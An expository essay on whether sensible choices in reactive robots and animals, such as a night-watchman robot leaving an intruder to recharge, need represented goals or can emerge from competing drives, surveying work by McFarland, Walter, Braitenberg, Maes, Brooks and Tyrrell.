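# Apparent rationality in reactive agents: must sensible choices be programmed, or can they arise from interacting drives?

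## The question: a robot that leaves its task to save its battery

Reactive agents are machines or animals that act on what they currently sense and a few internal variables, such as the charge left in a battery, without planning ahead. Some nevertheless behave much as a careful planner would. Biologists, roboticists and philosophers disagree about whether this sensible behavior must be programmed or can arise from simple, competing tendencies.

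In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), David McFarland imagined a robot that works as a night watchman. It has to identify intruders and call for help when necessary. It also has to manage its own energy supply so that it can work again the next night.

Suppose an intruder climbs through a window when the robot's battery is down to 18 per cent. The robot's sensors detect him, but it turns away and drives to its charger. The next morning, the owner watches the recording and says the robot chose to protect its battery.

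That sentence claims much more than the recording shows, which is a robot, an intruder and a change of direction. The owner has added that the robot moved in order to charge its battery, and has implied that it weighed charging against catching the intruder. But two very different robots could have produced the same recording. One computes that a chase would use 8 per cent of its charge and the trip to the charger 12, finds that its remaining 18 per cent will not cover both, and drops the chase. The other has a single rule, which sends it to the charger whenever the battery is below 20 per cent, whether or not there is an intruder. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, call a fixed threshold a standard approach both in the research literature and in commercial robots.

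### Self-sufficiency, drives and action selection

The watchman's problem was described before McFarland's book. In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed that his colleagues study an imaginary "Fungus Eater", a robot alone on a distant planet that collects uranium ore and feeds on a local fungus. Everything it does uses energy, including thinking, and it dies if its store of fungus runs out. Pfeifer and Scheier use the story in their textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* to introduce self-sufficiency, an agent's ability to keep itself supplied with energy while it does its work. A robot on a power cable is not self-sufficient, and neither is a robot that collects soda cans but recharges for so long that more cans pile up than it could ever clear. A self-sufficient agent has to avoid both running out of energy and falling too far behind on its work to catch up, and the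 robot cannot collect cans while it recharges.

The robot therefore needs some way to settle which activity goes ahead. Researchers call this action selection, which *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* defines as "resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives". According to *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, a good mechanism favours the behaviour with the strongest support from internal and external cues, allows only one at a time, and keeps the others from interfering. The word "selection" can mislead because it suggests a selector. A module may compare the options and issue an order, but there may equally be several processes running side by side, one of which happens to gain control of the wheels.

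A drive is an internal tendency towards one kind of activity. Its strength changes with the agent's state and surroundings, and the agent need not feel anything to have one. The watchman's drive to recharge might grow with its deficit (how far the battery has fallen below full) and with a cue (an outside signal that the activity is possible now), such as a charger close by. Its drive to investigate might grow with noise and movement.

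### Was the goal programmed, and is it represented?

Arguments about robots like the watchman often confuse whether anybody programmed the goal of keeping the battery charged with whether the robot represents that goal.

A goal is programmed if a designer deliberately built it into the agent, in whatever form. Whether the agent represents the goal depends instead on how it works now: some identifiable state inside it must stand for the goal, and the agent must use that state to choose its actions. A battery gauge on its own does not represent a goal, because its reading stands at most for the charge the robot has, not the charge it is to reach. The stored threshold of 20 per cent is harder to classify. A goal is implicit if the agent's organisation tends to bring about an outcome that nothing inside the agent stands for.

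The answers can come apart, which makes four combinations.

A planner's coded goal is both programmed and represented. Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, worked this way. A computer outside the robot turned its camera's pictures into sentences of formal logic, and a planning program called STRIPS used them to find a sequence of actions. A watchman robot built like Shakey would store the sentence "the battery is charged" as a goal and search for actions that make it true.

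A designer can also build a robot to pursue a goal without representing that goal in the machine. For the watchman, the designer can set up two drives, let the stronger one control the wheels, and adjust their strengths until the robot reliably gets home in time. The robot itself contains only two quantities and a comparison between them. McFarland calls this a goal-seeking system, one that works towards a goal "without the goal being represented within the system", as quoted in *Guilty Robots* (2009), Man Without Qualities' blog post on the book. The computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein turned this idea into a method. According to Clancey's *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (1989), Rosenschein wrote a formal specification of how the robot's states should relate to the states of its surroundings, then compiled it into a circuit. The designer used the knowledge in the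 specification to derive the circuit, without storing that knowledge in the robot.

H. R. Everett's *A Computer Controlled Sentry Robot* describes a real robot watchman, a home-built machine that checks a house for fire, smoke, flooding and intruders. It mostly stands still and listens, patrolling only at random intervals to conserve battery power. Saving power is Everett's reason for this design, but a timer that sets off occasional patrols will save power whether or not anything in the robot represents that goal.

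A good example of a goal that an agent represents but nobody programmed is harder to find. Suppose engineers train a neural network to run the watchman and reward it only for reporting intruders. A robot with a flat battery can't report anyone, so training favours networks that recharge. Suppose researchers then find a pattern of activity in the trained network that represents a full battery, and altering that pattern changes the robot's trips to the charger. The network would then represent a goal that nobody had programmed. The thesis *Towards Planning* gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, although it offers a hypothesis about where planning comes from rather than an observed case. Its central hypothesis is that the ability to plan developed out of reactive control. It favours neural networks for studying this because the demands of the task shape them more than the designer's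 biases do.

Last, a goal may be neither programmed nor represented. The best candidates for this case come from evolutionary robotics. Inman Harvey's *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* describes the procedure he and his colleagues at the University of Sussex use. They begin with random strings of 0s and 1s and translate each string into the wiring of a robot's artificial nervous system. They score each robot on a task, breed from the better ones with a few random changes, and repeat over many generations. No individual robot receives feedback about its score. The resulting controllers are often too tangled to analyse fully, but researchers who have analysed them typically find no planning module and no obvious internal representations of outside objects.

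The claim that a robot's goal was unprogrammed looks weak if the experimenter scored it for reaching a light and it reaches the light. The claim looks stronger when the behaviour was not what the experimenter scored. Harvey gives the example of scoring robots by how far they travel in a fixed time, in the hope that they will learn to cross a crowded floor. Evolution tends to produce robots that spin rapidly in a tight circle. An evolved watchman robot would be a clear case of an unprogrammed goal if its makers scored it only for hours on patrol and it came to recharge because the lineages that ran flat died out. Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010), in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, came close to this with a simulated robot that had to manage two resources under the constraints of an artificial metabolism. They report that motivation-like states emerged in it. They also credit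 their robots with some capacity to anticipate, so the controllers may have represented something.

Asking a robot's designer why it behaved as it did may reveal little, as McFarland shows with a thought experiment in an extract on OUPblog. You are working with a sheepdog robot whose overriding rule is to keep the flock together. One sheep is lame and you would like to leave it behind, so you order the robot to speed up. It barely responds, so you repeat the order. Suddenly it races ahead, abandons the lame sheep and rounds up the others. You might conclude that the robot believed this was what you wanted. When you ask the designer, you learn that you had a newer model, like the old one "but a bit more intelligent". This tells you who was responsible for the behaviour, but not what went on inside the robot. The designer of a trained or evolved controller may be unable to explain any more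 than this, and an animal, as McFarland points out, has no designer to ask.

### Two senses of "rational"

The word "rational" is similarly ambiguous, and Harvey separates its two senses. In its primary sense it applies to explicit reasoning, as when a mathematician follows the steps of a proof or engineers work out what curve an aeroplane's body should have. In its derived sense it applies to anything whose form fits its function as though someone had reasoned it out. A dolphin's curves are close to the best available for swimming, and one can give good reasons for them, but natural selection produced them without any reasoning. Harvey calls this "as-if" rationality. He notes that it came first in history, since explicit reasoning itself evolved in one species because it suited that species' way of life.

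If going to the charger at 18 per cent was a good policy, it was rational in the as-if sense for every version of the watchman described so far. Harvey restricts explicit reasoning to humans, who have language to reason in, so on his usage even a planner like Shakey would not automatically qualify. The owner who says "it chose to protect its battery" has evidence of as-if rationality but describes it in words that suit explicit reasoning.

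### The observer's description and the mechanism

Researchers call the general form of this mistake the frame-of-reference problem. It consists of treating an observer's description of behaviour as a description of the mechanism that produces it, although one does not follow from the other. Clancey distinguishes the designer's assumptions about what the world contains, the actual interaction between the robot and its surroundings, and the observer's theory of the patterns in the robot's behaviour. He criticised the artificial intelligence of his day for taking the observer's patterns, calling them knowledge, and storing them in the robot's memory as though they had been causing the behaviour.

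The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg devised a toy vehicle that shows the gap clearly. Each of its two front light sensors drives the motor of the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. When a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. If the lamp moves, the vehicle follows. An observer would say that the vehicle seeks the light, and could predict its movements quite well on that basis, but no part of the wiring could be labelled "seeking".

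The same gap appears in more elaborate machines. AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen, draws people standing in gardens, and viewers see figures arranged in depth. Clancey reports that the program follows simple constraints on a flat surface, such as finding enough space for the next figure, and that viewers attribute the depth to the drawing. In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, Pfeifer and Scheier make a similar point about animals. When an ethologist says that an insect's task is to stock its nest, this need mean only that the insect's behavior results in food ending up there.

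A wrong description of an agent can last a long time if nothing tests it. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a robot shoots at blue things, and onlookers conclude that its aim is to rid the world of blue. Then it is put in a room with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot shoots the hologram, ignores the projector, and does the same on every later visit. An agent that wanted less blue in the world would have targeted the projector. The essay adds that a robot able to study its own behaviour but not its code might make the same mistake about itself.

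The watchman may still have a goal. An observer who said that Shakey was trying to reach a certain room could have been right about its mechanism as well as its behaviour. Because of the frame-of-reference problem, the recording of one night is not enough to establish whether the watchman has a goal, and the people who have thought hardest about such cases disagree about what would be.

### Four positions

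- Some hold that interacting drives are enough: a sensible choice between intruder and charger needs only drives that compete under a simple rule, such as doing whichever activity has the largest product of deficit and cue.
- Others hold that an agent has a goal only if it represents one, which is the condition McFarland sets for calling a system goal-directed.
- For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the watchman has the goal of a charged battery if one can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that goal, a strategy he named the intentional stance.
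- On the remaining view only a system that maintains itself, as a living body does, has goals of its own, and the watchman's goals are on loan from the people who built it.

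## The view that interacting drives are enough

People who think interacting drives are enough have been able to cite working machines since the late 1940s. They claim that an agent can work, stop, recharge and return to work at sensible times without any internal representation of a charged battery as a goal.

### Tortoises and vehicles

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built the first of these machines in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. He named them Elmer and Elsie, but most people called them tortoises because they had shells. Each shell covered three wheels, a photocell, a contact that closed when the shell hit something, a motor for driving, another for steering, and two vacuum tubes, which did the job transistors do now.

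The steering motor turned the front wheel and the photocell together, so they always pointed the same way. In the dark the motor ran continuously, so the tortoise moved in loops while the photocell swept the room. Moderate light on the photocell stopped the motor, so the tortoise drove towards the lamp. Very bright light started the motor again, and the tortoise veered off.

Recharging took very little extra machinery. Walter put the charger in a hutch with a bright lamp. A tortoise with a fresh battery approached the hutch, then turned away from the glare. As the battery ran down, the amplifier behind the photocell lost sensitivity, so the glare attracted the tortoise as moderate light would, and it drove in. Once it had charged, the lamp repelled it again. The tortoise did not need a battery gauge or a stored threshold for when to return.

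Visitors saw what looked like an animal that explored, grew hungry and went home to feed. In front of a mirror, a tortoise could even seem to recognise itself. Each tortoise carried a small lamp that lit only while the steering motor ran. The lamp's reflection stopped the motor, which put the lamp out. With the reflection gone, the motor and lamp started again, and the cycle repeated, so the tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the mirror. In *The Living Brain* (1953), Walter, who had wired the lamp himself and knew how simple the mechanism was, remarked that the same behaviour in an animal might pass for evidence of some self-awareness.

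Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) makes a similar point with thought experiments. The light-following vehicle described earlier has crossed wires, and light speeds up its wheels, so it charges at the lamp and hits it. Braitenberg called it aggressive. With uncrossed wires, the vehicle turns away from the lamp and slows down at a safe distance, like a coward. If light slows the wheels instead, a vehicle with uncrossed wires comes to rest facing the lamp, which Braitenberg called love. One with crossed wires lingers near the lamp, then turns away and drifts towards another, like an explorer. He concluded that such machines are much easier to invent than to work out from the outside, and that observers who try usually guess something more complicated than the truth.

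In *Cognitive Perspectives on Robot Behavior*, Billing illustrates the same risk with a parable by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. An ant's track across a beach may twist because of the terrain, but an observer might credit the ant with elaborate navigation.

Braitenberg's simplest vehicles can't save their batteries, though, because nothing inside them changes, so a lamp has the same effect on them at the end of the night as at the start. In Walter's tortoise, the battery did affect the response to light, but only through a quirk of one amplifier. McFarland and his colleagues wanted a general rule for combining an agent's internal state with what it senses.

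### The cue-deficit rule

Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, traces the rule to a theoretical analysis of animal behaviour that Sibly and McFarland published in 1976. They treated an animal's condition as a point in a space with one axis for each internal variable, such as hunger, thirst or temperature. A boundary called the lethal hull surrounds the region where the animal can live. They assigned a penalty to each deficit and looked for the behaviour that would keep the penalties low.

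They made the cost the square of the deficit, so that one large deficit is worse than two half its size. Suppose an animal is short of water by an amount *d*. Drinking a small amount *e* lowers the cost from *d*² to (*d* − *e*)², a reduction of about 2*de*. How fast the animal can drink depends on the water's availability, *r*, and its accessibility, *k*, which limits how quickly the animal can take the water in. Drinking therefore lowers the cost at a rate of about 2 × *d* × *r* × *k*. Since the 2 is the same for every activity, the animal brings the total cost down fastest at this moment by doing whatever has the largest *d* × *r* × *k*.

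McFarland and Emmet Spier later merged *r* and *k* into a single cue. This gives the cue-deficit rule, under which an agent does the activity with the largest product of deficit and cue. According to Wawerla, the square was chosen purely for mathematical reasons. With a cube, the same steps would have given *d*² × *r* × *k*, and recharging a nearly flat battery would have taken priority more easily. The derivation makes the rule plausible but can't show that the rule keeps an agent alive.

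The night watchman robot illustrates the rule. Its energy deficit is the percentage of battery charge it has used, and its work deficit, the patrolling it still has to do, is assumed to stay at 40. At its post the work cue is 0.9, so the product for work is 36. The charger is some way off and has a cue of 0.5, so the product for recharging is half the energy deficit. That product exceeds 36 once the energy deficit passes 72, so the robot leaves its post to recharge when its battery falls below 28 per cent.

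An intruder raises the work cue to 1.0 and the product for work to 40. The robot will then leave only if its energy deficit is above 80. When it reaches the charger, the charger's cue is 1.0 and the work cue has dropped to 0.3, because the robot detects little sign of work from there. The product for work is now only 12, and the robot keeps charging until its energy deficit has fallen to 12.

| Situation | Energy deficit | Work deficit × cue | Energy deficit × cue | What the robot does |
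|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its post, all quiet | 70 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 | Patrols |
| At its post, all quiet | 74 | 40 × 0.9 = 36 | 74 × 0.5 = 37 | Leaves to recharge |
| Intruder in view | 75 | 40 × 1.0 = 40 | 75 × 0.5 = 37.5 | Attends to the intruder |
| Intruder in view | 85 | 40 × 1.0 = 40 | 85 × 0.5 = 42.5 | Ignores the intruder and leaves |
| At the charger | 40 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 40 × 1.0 = 40 | Charges |
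| At the charger | 11 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | 11 × 1.0 = 11 | Goes back to work |

The robot watchman in McFarland's story had 18 per cent of its charge left when it turned away from the intruder, which is an energy deficit of 82. The products are 41 for energy and 40 for work. Because the product for energy is slightly larger, the robot leaves, and its owner sees the same recording as in the story.

Over a whole night, the owner would see the robot patrol until its battery is down to 28 per cent, then charge to 88 per cent before returning. This looks like a sensible policy, since a robot that went back to work after each brief charge would spend the night travelling. Yet nobody programmed either threshold or the 60-point gap between them. The gap comes from the layout. If the charger were right beside the robot's post, so that the work cue was always 0.9 and the charger's always 1.0, both switching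 points would move to a deficit of 36 and the gap would close. This is emergence in Billing's sense, because the behaviour arises from the interaction between the robot and its environment without being explicitly defined in the controller.

The example ignores that a real watchman would fall behind on its patrols while it charged. If its work deficit grew to 60 in that time, the product for work at the charger would be 18, and the watchman would leave with 82 per cent charge instead of 88. A backlog of work therefore shortens the recharge, again without a rule for it.

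### From the rule to robots and simulations

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, used the rule in real robots, which computed their cues from current sensor readings. When a robot could not sense a charging station, its energy cue was zero. The rule multiplies the cue by the deficit, so the result was also zero, and the robot would have worked until its battery went flat. They fixed this with an "ambient cue", a small constant that keeps every cue above zero. Wawerla describes it as the robot's trust that a resource is available somewhere. A stricter reader might call it knowledge about the world that the designers put in by hand.

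The robots came from a project in Brussels that the computer scientist Luc Steels had set up with McFarland. A blue light marked the charging station in an arena, and boxes with lamps on top competed with the robots for a constant supply of energy. The robots' work was to bump into the boxes, which cut the boxes' consumption for a while.

Steels's own program for the arena goes further than the cue-deficit rule because it never selects one activity over the others. Six simple processes run at the same time, and each adds to or subtracts from the wheel speeds. One process pulls the speed towards a cruising value. Another subtracts an amount that grows with the energy available from the charger. In the charging station, the subtraction cancels the cruising speed and the robot stops. When the battery is full enough, or the lamp boxes have drained the supply, the subtraction shrinks and the robot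 rolls away.

McFarland and Spier described the resulting behaviour as a basic cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Each round of the cycle traces a loop on a plot of the robot's energy against the money it earns for its owner. A robot that has to pay for its electricity traces a different loop from one that charges for free. The loop need not close, since a profitable robot begins each round richer. Survival depends on where the loop drifts. A watchman that uses 60 points of charge per round and recovers 58 looks healthy on any one night, but it is two points closer to the lethal hull after every round. Wawerla regards these cycles as a description and rationalisation of behaviour, and it is not clear to him how they would help to generate it.

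The most systematic test came in a simulation. Spier and McFarland (1997), in *Possibly Optimal Decision-Making under Self-sufficiency and Autonomy*, gave an agent two resources to keep up in a two-dimensional world, the smallest problem in which an agent has to divide its time. They varied how far it could see and how the resources were spread, and compared the cue-deficit rule with four alternatives, which Wawerla lists:

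- Go to whichever resource is nearest.
- Go for the resource with the larger deficit, and search for it if it is out of sight.
- Forecast both deficits after each possible trip, including what the journey would use up, and take the trip with the lowest total cost.
- Make the same forecast, but settle for the nearest resource if the preferred one is out of sight.

The cue-deficit rule did very well in every environment. Only the forecast with a fallback beat it, and only where twenty resources were scattered and the agent could not see far. Wawerla judges from the published graphs that going by the larger deficit and the forecast without a fallback both did badly. Spier and McFarland report that the mechanisms closest to cost functions adapted poorly and dithered, whereas those based on motivational tendencies did better and showed opportunism. An opportunistic agent on its way to water will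 stop for food it passes, because the food's cue has suddenly become much stronger.

This result supports the drives view more than one might expect, because the forecasting agent did poorly even though it looks one step ahead. A little foresight can therefore be worse than none, though a planner that looks many steps ahead might still win. Wawerla also judged that going to the nearest resource worked remarkably well, even though that strategy ignores the agent's needs, so the test world was fairly forgiving.

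Such rules can do well partly because an internal variable is also a record of past experience. An animal that has been finding little food is hungry, so its hunger reflects how the search has been going. According to *Trust your gut*, a study of how animals can decide under uncertainty, acting on physiological state is almost as effective as optimal Bayesian learning, in which the animal would revise its estimates correctly with every new piece of evidence. Since brains take a lot of energy to grow and run, natural selection could well favour the simpler method.

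Wawerla and Vaughan object, however, that the rule is purely reactive and ignores the resources used in switching between activities. In the example, the watchman has 20 per cent of its charge left when it leaves an intruder to recharge. That is enough if the trip to the charger takes 12 per cent but not if it takes 25, and the rule doesn't compare the charge left with the charge needed. Moving the charger further away even makes the robot leave later, because the cue gets weaker. Somebody can tune the cues until the robot reaches the charger every time in a familiar building, but the margin of safety depends on the building staying the same.

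### Dithering between nearly equal drives

Spier and McFarland's cost-based agents suffered from dithering, the classic failure of competing drives. They kept switching between two activities and got little done on either.

An agent that always goes for its larger deficit can starve even when food and water are both available. Suppose it arrives at the food with a hunger of 52 and a thirst of 51. Two bites bring its hunger down to 50, so it leaves for the water. The walk adds 2 to both deficits, and it arrives with a hunger of 52 and a thirst of 53. Two sips bring its thirst down to 51, so it goes back to the food, arriving with a hunger of 54 and a thirst of 53. Both deficits are now 2 points higher than when it first reached the food, and they will keep rising with each round trip.

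Multiplying each drive by its cue fixes the problem for this particular agent. Suppose the food at hand has a cue of 1.0 and the distant water has a cue of 0.5. The agent that arrives with a hunger of 52 and a thirst of 51 now eats until its hunger is below 25.5 before leaving for the water. With every step, the cue for water rises and the cue for food falls, so the agent's preference for water grows as it approaches. The watchman's trip to the charger is stable for the same reason.

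However, this cure depends on the layout and fails where the cues barely differ. A more general remedy is to favour the agent's current activity, for example by adding 10 per cent to that activity's product, but this can also delay a necessary switch. The bonus raises the watchman's product for dealing with an intruder from 40 to 44, so it stays until its energy deficit passes 88. It then has 12 per cent of its charge left, only as much as the trip home used in the earlier example. A designer can also make an activity run for a minimum time, or weaken an activity the longer it runs so that a neglected one eventually gets its turn. Blumberg (1996), in a doctoral thesis on animated creatures, listed finding the right amount of persistence among five key problems in building them. An animal with too little persistence dithers, while one with too much may keep grazing as a lion approaches.

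### Maes's network

Cue and deficit determine which of two activities an agent carries out, but they don't explain how it performs several steps in the right order, such as finding the charger, driving to it and plugging in. Planners are designed to order steps towards an outcome, so a drives theorist has to address how an agent could do this without one.

In 1989 the computer scientist Pattie Maes proposed a network that produces sequences of actions without making a plan. Each node is a small unit of competence, with lists of the conditions that must hold before it can run, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. Each node also has a level of activation, a number that rises and falls. For the watchman robot, "charge" can run only when the robot is at the charger, and makes the battery full. "Drive to charger" can run only when the charger is in view, and puts the robot at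 the charger. "Look round" has no conditions and brings the charger into view.

At every tick the network goes through the same steps:

1. Facts that currently hold send activation to the nodes that have them as conditions. Goals send activation to the nodes that would achieve them, and goals already achieved take activation away from nodes that would undo them.
2. A node that can't yet run passes some of its activation back to nodes that would supply its missing conditions. A node that can run passes some forward to nodes that its effects would enable. Nodes also weaken others that would destroy their conditions.
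3. The network rescales all the levels so that their average stays constant.
4. Among the nodes whose conditions all hold and whose activation is above a threshold, the most active one runs, and its activation returns to zero. If no node qualifies, the threshold drops by 10 per cent and the network tries again.

An example with invented figures, limited to the backward spread, shows how an order emerges. The goal of a full battery gives "charge" 100 units. The robot is not at the charger, so "charge" passes half of that to "drive to charger", which passes half of its 50 to "look round". Only "look round" can run, at 25, and it brings the charger into view. "Drive to charger" can then run at 50, and once the robot has arrived, "charge" can run at 100. If a faint noise gives "investigate" 40 units, the robot will investigate while it is still looking for the charger, because 40 is more than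 25, but will ignore the noise once the charger is in view, even though nobody stored the sequence or this change in priorities.

Peach (2019), in *Dynamic Networks for Robotic Control and Behaviour Selection in Interactive Environments*, describes behaviour networks as reactive systems that can work in unstructured, changing surroundings because they select behaviours based on the current state. But Maes's network is awkward evidence for the drives view. It has no plan, but it explicitly represents "the battery is full" as a goal, and activation starts from that goal. Maes's 1991 version for an artificial creature replaced goals with motivations such as hunger. This version is closer to a drive model, but its nodes still contain lists of the effects they will produce.

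### Brooks's layers

A typical robot of the 1980s passed its sensor data through a chain of stages: perceive, build a model of the world, plan, act. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to replace the whole chain, not just the planning stage. He divided the robot into complete layers that each connect sensing to movement, and called the design the subsumption architecture. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) reproduces a diagram from Brooks in which the lowest layer avoids objects and the layers above it wander, explore and build maps. Each layer does its own sensing, issues its own commands and can override signals in the layers below.

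In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks describes a robot's approach to a recharging outlet in terms of what its camera receives. The outlet's image must appear in every frame and never shrink from one frame to the next. The designer must prove in advance that, given readings in the allowed range, the robot's next movement will produce readings that are also in the range. If the proof holds, the robot reaches the outlet. A conventional designer would have the robot estimate the outlet's position and steer towards the estimate, which goes wrong when the sensors are noisy. In Brooks's design, the designer's analysis accounts for the uncertainty about the outlet's position, so the robot doesn't have to. Brooks similarly treats "looking for a recharge station" as something an observer might say a robot is doing.

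Brooks also argues that planning deserves only some of the credit for the success of Shakey, the planning robot of the late 1960s. Its planner used simple commands that worked because engineers had built them as tight loops between sensing and movement, with no world model. These loops handled the problem when a block slid in an unexpected way.

Layers handle conflict between drives crudely, however. The obvious layered design for the watchman puts a recharging layer above a patrol layer, which makes it the same as the single-rule robot from the beginning of the report. A designer could add layers for special cases such as an intruder, but a graded trade-off needs a common scale for comparing the strengths of patrolling and recharging, as in the cue-deficit rule.

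Brooks's colleagues also soon began using internal records. Brooks praises a robot by Maja Matarić that built maps as it wandered indoors, and he calls it much more than reactive. Its maps recorded which of its detectors had fired as it moved, instead of listing objects such as doors and walls. These maps were still representations, though very different from Shakey's sentences of logic.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

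By the early 1990s researchers had several designs for action selection but little evidence about which was best. Tyrrell thought the robots of the time were too limited to settle the matter, since they could do little more than move around an uncluttered floor. He therefore simulated a small omnivorous animal living in harsh conditions and tried different mechanisms for controlling it.

Bryson summarizes the design in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*. The animal, a male, has six problems: finding water and three kinds of nutrient, escaping from cats and birds of prey, avoiding hazards such as cliffs and wandering herds, grooming, getting home to its den to sleep, and mating. It is blind at night. By day it misperceives most things that are not right beside it, unless it rears up to look around, which exposes it to predators. Its score is the number of times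 it mates in its lifetime. The score correlates closely with lifespan, but a long life doesn't guarantee a mate.

Because chance details of the simulation affect the scores, Tyrrell ran his tests in four versions of the world. One was the standard version. In another, the animal's visibility depended on the time of day, the vegetation and its own activity. A third tripled the noise in the animal's navigation and halved the map it could remember. The last made the animal more likely to carry out the wrong action, and changed how much energy actions used and how conspicuous they were.

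Five mechanisms competed. Two came from older theories of animal behaviour: Clark Hull's drive theory and Konrad Lorenz's hydraulic model, in which the pressure behind an activity builds up like water in a tank. The other three were Maes's network, Rosenblatt and Payton's network for robots, and Tyrrell's own extension of the robot network. Tyrrell's extension performed best, and he considered it nearly optimal. Maes's network did particularly badly. One reason, according to Bryson, is that it does not favour actions that satisfy a need, such as eating, over actions that only bring the animal closer to satisfying it.

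The winning design lets every drive influence the final choice of movement. Suppose food lies to the north and a predator to the north-west. Hunger adds 10 points to north and 8 to north-east, while fear subtracts 7 from north and 1 from north-east. The totals are 3 and 7, so the animal goes north-east, which gets it most of the way to the food at little risk. If the strongest drive alone had set the direction, the animal would have either walked past the predator or fled and gone hungry. Tyrrell's extension also lowers the scores of options that are far away or poorly remembered. His rule for combining the points considers the strongest support for an action and the strongest opposition to it separately, which worked significantly better than adding up all the points.

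So drives can handle a life with six kinds of problem if they interact in the right way. Tyrrell's comparison didn't include a planner, so it can't show that drives do as well as one. The simulation also supplied the animal's remembered directions to its den, food and water, so the animal acted on more than what it currently sensed. Tyrrell says that mechanisms like these are "to some extent goal-driven", because the behaviour tends to correct whatever has gone wrong in the animal's body or surroundings. A drives theorist can accept such goals because they are implicit.

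Bryson later tested her own design, Edmund, in the same simulation, and it outperformed Tyrrell's winner. She compared it with the version Tyrrell himself had programmed, which reduces the risk that the rival system was built badly. At Edmund's top level, several drives run in parallel with a fixed order of priority. Below that, the animal attends to one thing at a time and ignores much of its surroundings. Bryson attributes Edmund's success to this selective attention, which she says simplifies the controller and so makes a good one easier to design or evolve. In her view, this benefit outweighs the loss of compromises between drives.

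Edmund also complicates the case for drives. Its main building block is a list of actions that tends to converge on a particular goal, and the top item is generally a "goal trigger", a test that ends the activity when the task is complete. A test for "the battery is full" is much closer to a represented goal than anything in the cue-deficit rule. The better of the two designs therefore has more goal-like parts, although it still has no planner.

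### What a working robot proves

Harvey sets out the argument behind all these machines. A roboticist can disprove the claim, often made, that some behaviour requires a special ingredient, such as foresight or an inner model, by building a machine that shows the behaviour and letting others inspect it to confirm that the ingredient is missing. Harvey calls this method "philosophy of mind with a screwdriver". He considers it more demanding than armchair philosophy because a robot built on a careless assumption will fail in front of its makers.

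He also makes clear that a mechanism that suffices for a behaviour need not be the one that humans or animals use. A gull that leaves its nest to feed may compare something like two products of deficit and cue, or it may also remember where the food is and anticipate how hungry it will be by evening. The watchman's performance, however good, doesn't show which of these the gull does.

The proof is also only as broad as the demonstration. Billing, who is sympathetic to reactive robotics, complains that its successes are usually handcrafted, and look more like cute examples of clever design than solutions to a real problem. Long sequences of different steps remain hard to produce this way. He also points out that one could derive a reactive controller from a planner by working out every plan in advance, much as Rosenschein compiled his specifications into circuits. (The related objection, that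 a designer chose the strengths of the drives, matters most to those who ask where a goal is represented.)

Steels tried to reduce how much the designer had to specify. In a simulated version of the Brussels arena, described by Wawerla, the robot began with three basic behaviours and no rules for when to use them. It generated random connections between a sensor and the strength of a behaviour, such as "align with the charger more as the battery falls". It tried each one for a short time and kept it if its energy level had been higher than before. Nobody had to write the connections by hand, but Steels did choose energy as the measure of success and started the robot in a small, easy arena. The roboticist Andreas Birk replied that the method learns too slowly to rescue a robot already in danger, and that what it learns depends largely on how long each trial lasts.

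How much an existence proof settles also depends on what it is said to show. The example disproves the claim that only a planner would leave a quiet post at 28 per cent charge, hold out until 20 per cent for an intruder, and then charge to 88 per cent before returning, because calculating two products and comparing them is enough to produce this behaviour. But someone who says that the watchman has no goal of keeping its battery charged can accept every number in that table, because they don't dispute what the robot does.

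## The view that a goal must be represented inside the agent

McFarland helped to devise the cue-deficit rule, yet by his own definitions a watchman that follows it is not goal-directed. He studied animal behaviour at Oxford and later became a professor of biological robotics at the University of the West of England. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), a debate between three scientists and three philosophers, he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the concept of goal-directed behaviour. In the same book, the philosopher Alan Montefiore argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts. Their positions conflict less than they seem to, since McFarland was writing about animals and Montefiore about beings that talk.

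### Three kinds of system

McFarland's doubts rest on a distinction between three kinds of system that may all reach the same outcome. Man Without Qualities quotes a summary of this distinction from a review of *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*.

A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour when it reaches the goal, for instance by stopping. One example is a robot floor cleaner that bumps around at random until its contacts touch the charging plates, then halts, though nothing steers it towards them. Woodlice similarly keep walking in dry air and slow down or stop in damp air, so they collect under logs without heading for them.

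Such a system usually registers a sign of the goal, and may not register the goal itself. Hill and colleagues, who study survival goals such as getting enough nutrition to the body's tissues, say in a passage quoted by the writer Stephen Downes that "markers" for goals start and stop an animal's actions. A meal ends long before the food reaches the tissues, so something else, such as a full stomach, has to end it. The floor cleaner will likewise stop on the plates even if the charger is unplugged.

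A goal-seeking system works towards a goal that it doesn't represent. The watchman with its two products is one example, and the moth is another. In *Intelligent Behaviour in Animals and Robots*, McFarland and Bösser (1993) treat moth hearing as a simple mechanism that works well. Many night-flying moths have ears with only one or two sensory cells each. When a distant bat calls on the left, the moth turns right and tends to end up out of the bat's range. It doesn't need to represent a place that is safe from bats to do this.

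Pendulums also tend towards an end state that they don't represent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau uses a pendulum returning to rest as his example of something that plainly has no goal, and a woodpecker hunting for grubs as his example of something that has one. McFarland can exclude the pendulum because his goal-seeking systems are designed, and he counts natural selection as a mindless designer.

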